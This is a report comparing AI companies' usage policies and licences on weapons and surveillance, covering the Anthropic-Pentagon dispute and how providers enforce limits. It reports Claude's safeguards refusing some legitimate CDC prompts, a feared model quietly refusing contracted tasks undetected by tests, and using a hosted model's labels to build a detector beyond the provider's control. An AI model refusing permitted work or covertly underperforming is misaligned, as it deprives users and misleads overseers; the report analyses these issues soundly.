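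OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the use of its services to develop, buy or use weapons. Customers also need the company's approval for any national-security, intelligence or law-enforcement purpose. Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy*, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, bans mounting weapons on drones, tracking people without their consent (including for "battlefield management"), and software for targeting or fire control.

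Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans help with terrorism and illegal activities, and tracking people without their consent, but has no general ban on weapons work. Meta's policy for Llama 4, a family of models released for download in April 2025, prohibits all military, warfare and espionage uses.

This table applies the published terms to four projects, assuming the customer has no special agreement. The policies don't mention weapon detectors, so the entries are interpretations.

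| Project | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A school's gun alarm | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A rifle detector for an army's gate cameras | Needs approval | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Banned |
| Police software that follows a protester from camera to camera | Needs approval and may still be banned | Banned | Banned without consent | Depends on the police's legal right to the data |
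| A program that aims a gun at anyone with a rifle | Banned without an exception | Banned | No specific ban | Banned |

Meta's ban depends on the user's field of work, so it covers even a harmless alarm at an army gate. Anthropic's policy depends more on what the software does and excludes no industry, which suits a dual-use product such as a rifle detector better. Even the school alarm could break Anthropic's rules if it advised the police to detain someone, because they ban software that suggests whom to investigate or arrest.

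Some of these terms would make a threat score like Meng's hard to build. OpenAI forbids classifying people by their personal traits or biometric data, and a score based partly on accent seems to do that. Anthropic bans inferring emotions except for medical or safety reasons, but a developer would probably claim the safety exception for measuring tone of voice.

Governments can often get different terms. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. In November 2024, Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama despite its general ban on military use.

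OpenAI decides on exceptions under separate principles for national-security partnerships. It rejects a categorical line between offence and defence in these principles because the same capability can serve either. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though it requires closer scrutiny. People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration, but they need not approve every action a system takes. A drone sent to attack anyone with a rifle in one valley for an hour might meet those conditions, although it would count as an autonomous weapon under the definition that states adopted in September.

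### Looser rules since 2024

Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words and kept a narrower ban on weapons. In its changelog, it described the revision as making the policies clearer and giving more guidance for each service, without mentioning that it had removed the general ban.

Google changed its policy more openly. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the company pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. *Google Revises AI Principles, Lifting Ban on Weapons and Surveillance Applications*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI removed their restrictions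 on military applications in 2024. All three companies loosened their restrictions, but their later terms still contain some.

A company can change its usage policy at any time, so a school or aid agency that relies on a supplier's promise not to work on weapons would need to put that promise in its contract with the supplier.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute tested whether a company could keep such limits when an army was one of its largest customers. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

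US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

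Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. It was also concerned that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, stressed that he supported military use of AI in general. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

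Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said the company's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If so, the objection is strong, because an officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company to respond. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more broadly that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on.

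On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

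Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, by two votes to one, on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Evidence cited in the California order counters part of this fear, because Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. But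 a company could train a new version to refuse certain military tasks, and tests might not reveal every refusal.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Both cases concern the government's power over a supplier, so neither will settle whether a model like Claude is fit to choose targets.

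OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* sets out limits similar to those Anthropic wanted, including no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The company said it would enforce them by running the models in the cloud, keeping control of its own safeguards and involving staff with security clearance. In an internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just won the work. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post drawing on readers' research into national-security law, objects that the laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself.

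### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Every picture and question a customer sends to a hosted model passes through computers that the provider or its partner controls. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to its support page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Anthropic may warn customers, slow their access or cut them off, and its software can block an answer immediately.

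These blocks stop some uses, including legitimate ones. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to let the agency do its work. A human-rights group that asks a hosted model to find rocket launchers in footage could have a similar problem. Anthropic has programmes that adjust safeguards for approved cybersecurity and life-science users, and it could set up a similar one for war crimes investigators.

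Hosting gives a provider much less control if the customer runs the system in a closed network. The California court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, the version for national-security work. The software recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. The company's two restrictions were "purely contractual". Anthropic might not have known if an analyst had used Claude Gov to pick out armed men for an autonomous drone.

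Developers usually have no contact with people who run downloaded copies of their models. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had built a military chatbot from one of Meta's Llama models. Meta said its terms did not authorise this, but it had no way to withdraw the files, and the researchers had already published their results.

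A hosted model can also help a developer make a detector that the provider doesn't control. The developer could ask the model to label 100,000 frames of video, train a small detector on the labels and run it on a laptop. Anthropic forbids using its models' outputs to train other models without permission. OpenAI forbids this only for models meant to replace its own, and a small rifle detector probably isn't one. OpenAI's separate ban on weapons work would still apply to a detector built for a weapon, but the labelling requests could look the same as those for a school alarm.

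### Three types of licence

Copyright owners can attach conditions to a dataset or model. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues released their clips of people handling guns under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC 3.0. Companies may use the clips commercially if they get permission first, according to the data page, *Action recognition and object detection dataset for firearm-related actions* (2023).

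Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, allow commercial use of a model but list forbidden uses, and anyone who redistributes the model must apply the same restrictions. The best-known early example, written for the language model BLOOM in 2022, forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime but contains no general ban on military use. The Allen Institute for AI wrote a stricter licence in 2023 that ruled out military weapons and military surveillance. It released a large text dataset under that licence but switched to more permissive terms for the dataset the following year.

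Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source licence may not forbid any field of use, so a licence that excludes armies or weapons doesn't qualify. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and Ultralytics' YOLO26 both have open-source licences. Anyone who distributes a modified version of YOLO26 or offers one to others over a network must share the source code, but companies that don't want to do this can buy a separate licence.

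| Licence | A company sells a school alarm | An army aims a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial | Needs permission | Possibly allowed if no company profits from it |
| RAIL | Usually allowed | Depends on the list of forbidden uses |
| Open-source | Allowed, sometimes with a duty to share code | Allowed, with the same duty if it applies |

A non-commercial licence therefore restricts a company that supplies schools more clearly than it restricts an army. Soldiers who train a detector for their own use aren't obviously seeking commercial advantage, though a defence contractor would be. The law in many countries is also unsettled on whether a licence for training images binds someone who has only the trained model's weights.

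Even a clear ban is hard to enforce against an army. The copyright owner first has to discover the breach, and armies keep much of their software secret. If the user is the US government, or a contractor acting with its authorisation, the owner can sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims but can't get an order to stop the use. The German company Bitmanagement sued there after the US Navy installed the company's 3D viewing software on hundreds of thousands of computers. Bitmanagement asked for almost $600 million, and the court awarded it $154,400.

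A researcher in Spain would have even less hope of enforcing a licence against the Russian army. Foreign states usually have immunity for military acts, and a Russian court is unlikely to rule against its own forces. A licence is more useful against an arms company with customers and assets in Europe. The company's lawyers may also advise it not to use a dataset with doubtful terms before anyone sues.

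### Conferences and ethics boards

Research conferences choose which papers to accept, but they mostly ask researchers to consider harm rather than avoid particular subjects. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring statements on broader impact in 2020 and replaced them with a checklist a year later. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, encourages researchers to discuss possible harms.

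NeurIPS also has a code of ethics that bars research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. A paper on finding rifles in CCTV footage would pass easily, even if an army later used the detector for targeting. A paper on guiding a drone towards a rifleman should fail, but it could pass if it called the rifleman an "object of interest". Reviewers see a short paper and can't check what a laboratory's sponsors intend to do with the results. The conferences also take money from many of the companies whose military and surveillance ties Garcia and Katirai traced.

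Conferences sometimes reject papers on ethical grounds, as NeurIPS did with four in 2020. Their authors could still post them online, where most computer vision researchers now read new work.

University ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study. A board would ask whether the four people in the firearm-action clips had agreed to be filmed and whether the guns were safe. Under US federal rules, the risks it weighs should not include the possible long-range effects of applying the results, such as harm to someone whom a detector mistakes for a gunman. Research that uses only public YouTube videos, as the Military Audio Dataset does, may not need a board's approval.

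Stanford University tried to fill this gap by making some research grants conditional on a review of risks to society. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, report that 58% of the researchers they surveyed said the review had influenced their project's design. This is encouraging because the review came before anyone had trained a model. But the figure is self-reported, and the projects were not specifically about weapons.

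Some universities refuse military research. Dozens of German universities have adopted "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful work, although Bavaria banned such clauses in 2024. A civil clause can keep a university out of a missile project, but it doesn't stop an army from downloading a weapon detector that the university built for school security.

### Whether to publish

A research group with a finished detector can publish everything, release part of it, or give it only to approved users. OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months while it watched for misuse. Two graduate students replicated the largest version before OpenAI released it. Meta limited its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week.

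Restricting access works better when people can use the material without receiving a copy. Ukraine's platform for sharing battlefield footage works this way, so a partner can't simply forward the collection to someone else. A developer that screens users can lose the export exemption for published software.

The best argument for openness is that outsiders can find faults. Yellapragada and colleagues could show how badly gun detectors transfer to real robberies because they had access to the models and footage. Nobody outside Meng's project can easily run a similar test on TACTIC-GRAPHS. Open models also help people with little money, such as a human-rights group sorting videos of cluster munitions. Such a group may also not want to upload witnesses' footage to a company's servers. A small country defending itself benefits in the same way.

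One argument for restraint is that publication can't be undone. A detector that looks harmless today may become much more useful to an attacker once someone else releases cheap software for steering drones. Another is that a university gets citations for publishing, but most of the risk falls on others, including people targeted by drones, who had no say in the decision.

Releasing an ordinary rifle detector seems better than withholding it. Similar models are already public, so withholding one more would barely slow an army down, while letting others test it could spare people from false alarms. The case for release is weaker for labelled battlefield footage, recordings of a particular army's radio traffic, and software that turns a detection into aiming instructions, because these are harder to replace and bring a user much closer to an attack. A group could publish its error rates and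 let outsiders submit test videos without releasing the weights, but it would have to pay for the computers and watch for people using the test service to choose targets.

### When a refusal has had an effect

The clearest case of a company interrupting military use of its services involves recorded speech. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September, after its own review supported parts of the report, the company disabled some of the storage and AI services the unit was using.

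Microsoft acted because journalists had uncovered the breach, which its own monitoring had not caught. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud. The refusal caused a delay and some expense, but there is no public evidence that the surveillance ended. Similarly, the builder of the voice-controlled rifle kept the gun after OpenAI cut off his access.

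Refusing to do the work at all has had mixed results. Google left Project Maven after thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and other companies took over. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, announced in February 2020 that he had given up computer vision research because of its military uses and effects on privacy. Other researchers released YOLOv4 two months later.

In 2018, more than 50 AI researchers said they would stop working with KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because it had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Within days, KAIST's president pledged that the university would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott. The centre stayed open, and a pledge about autonomous weapons does not rule out a detector that shows a soldier where to shoot.
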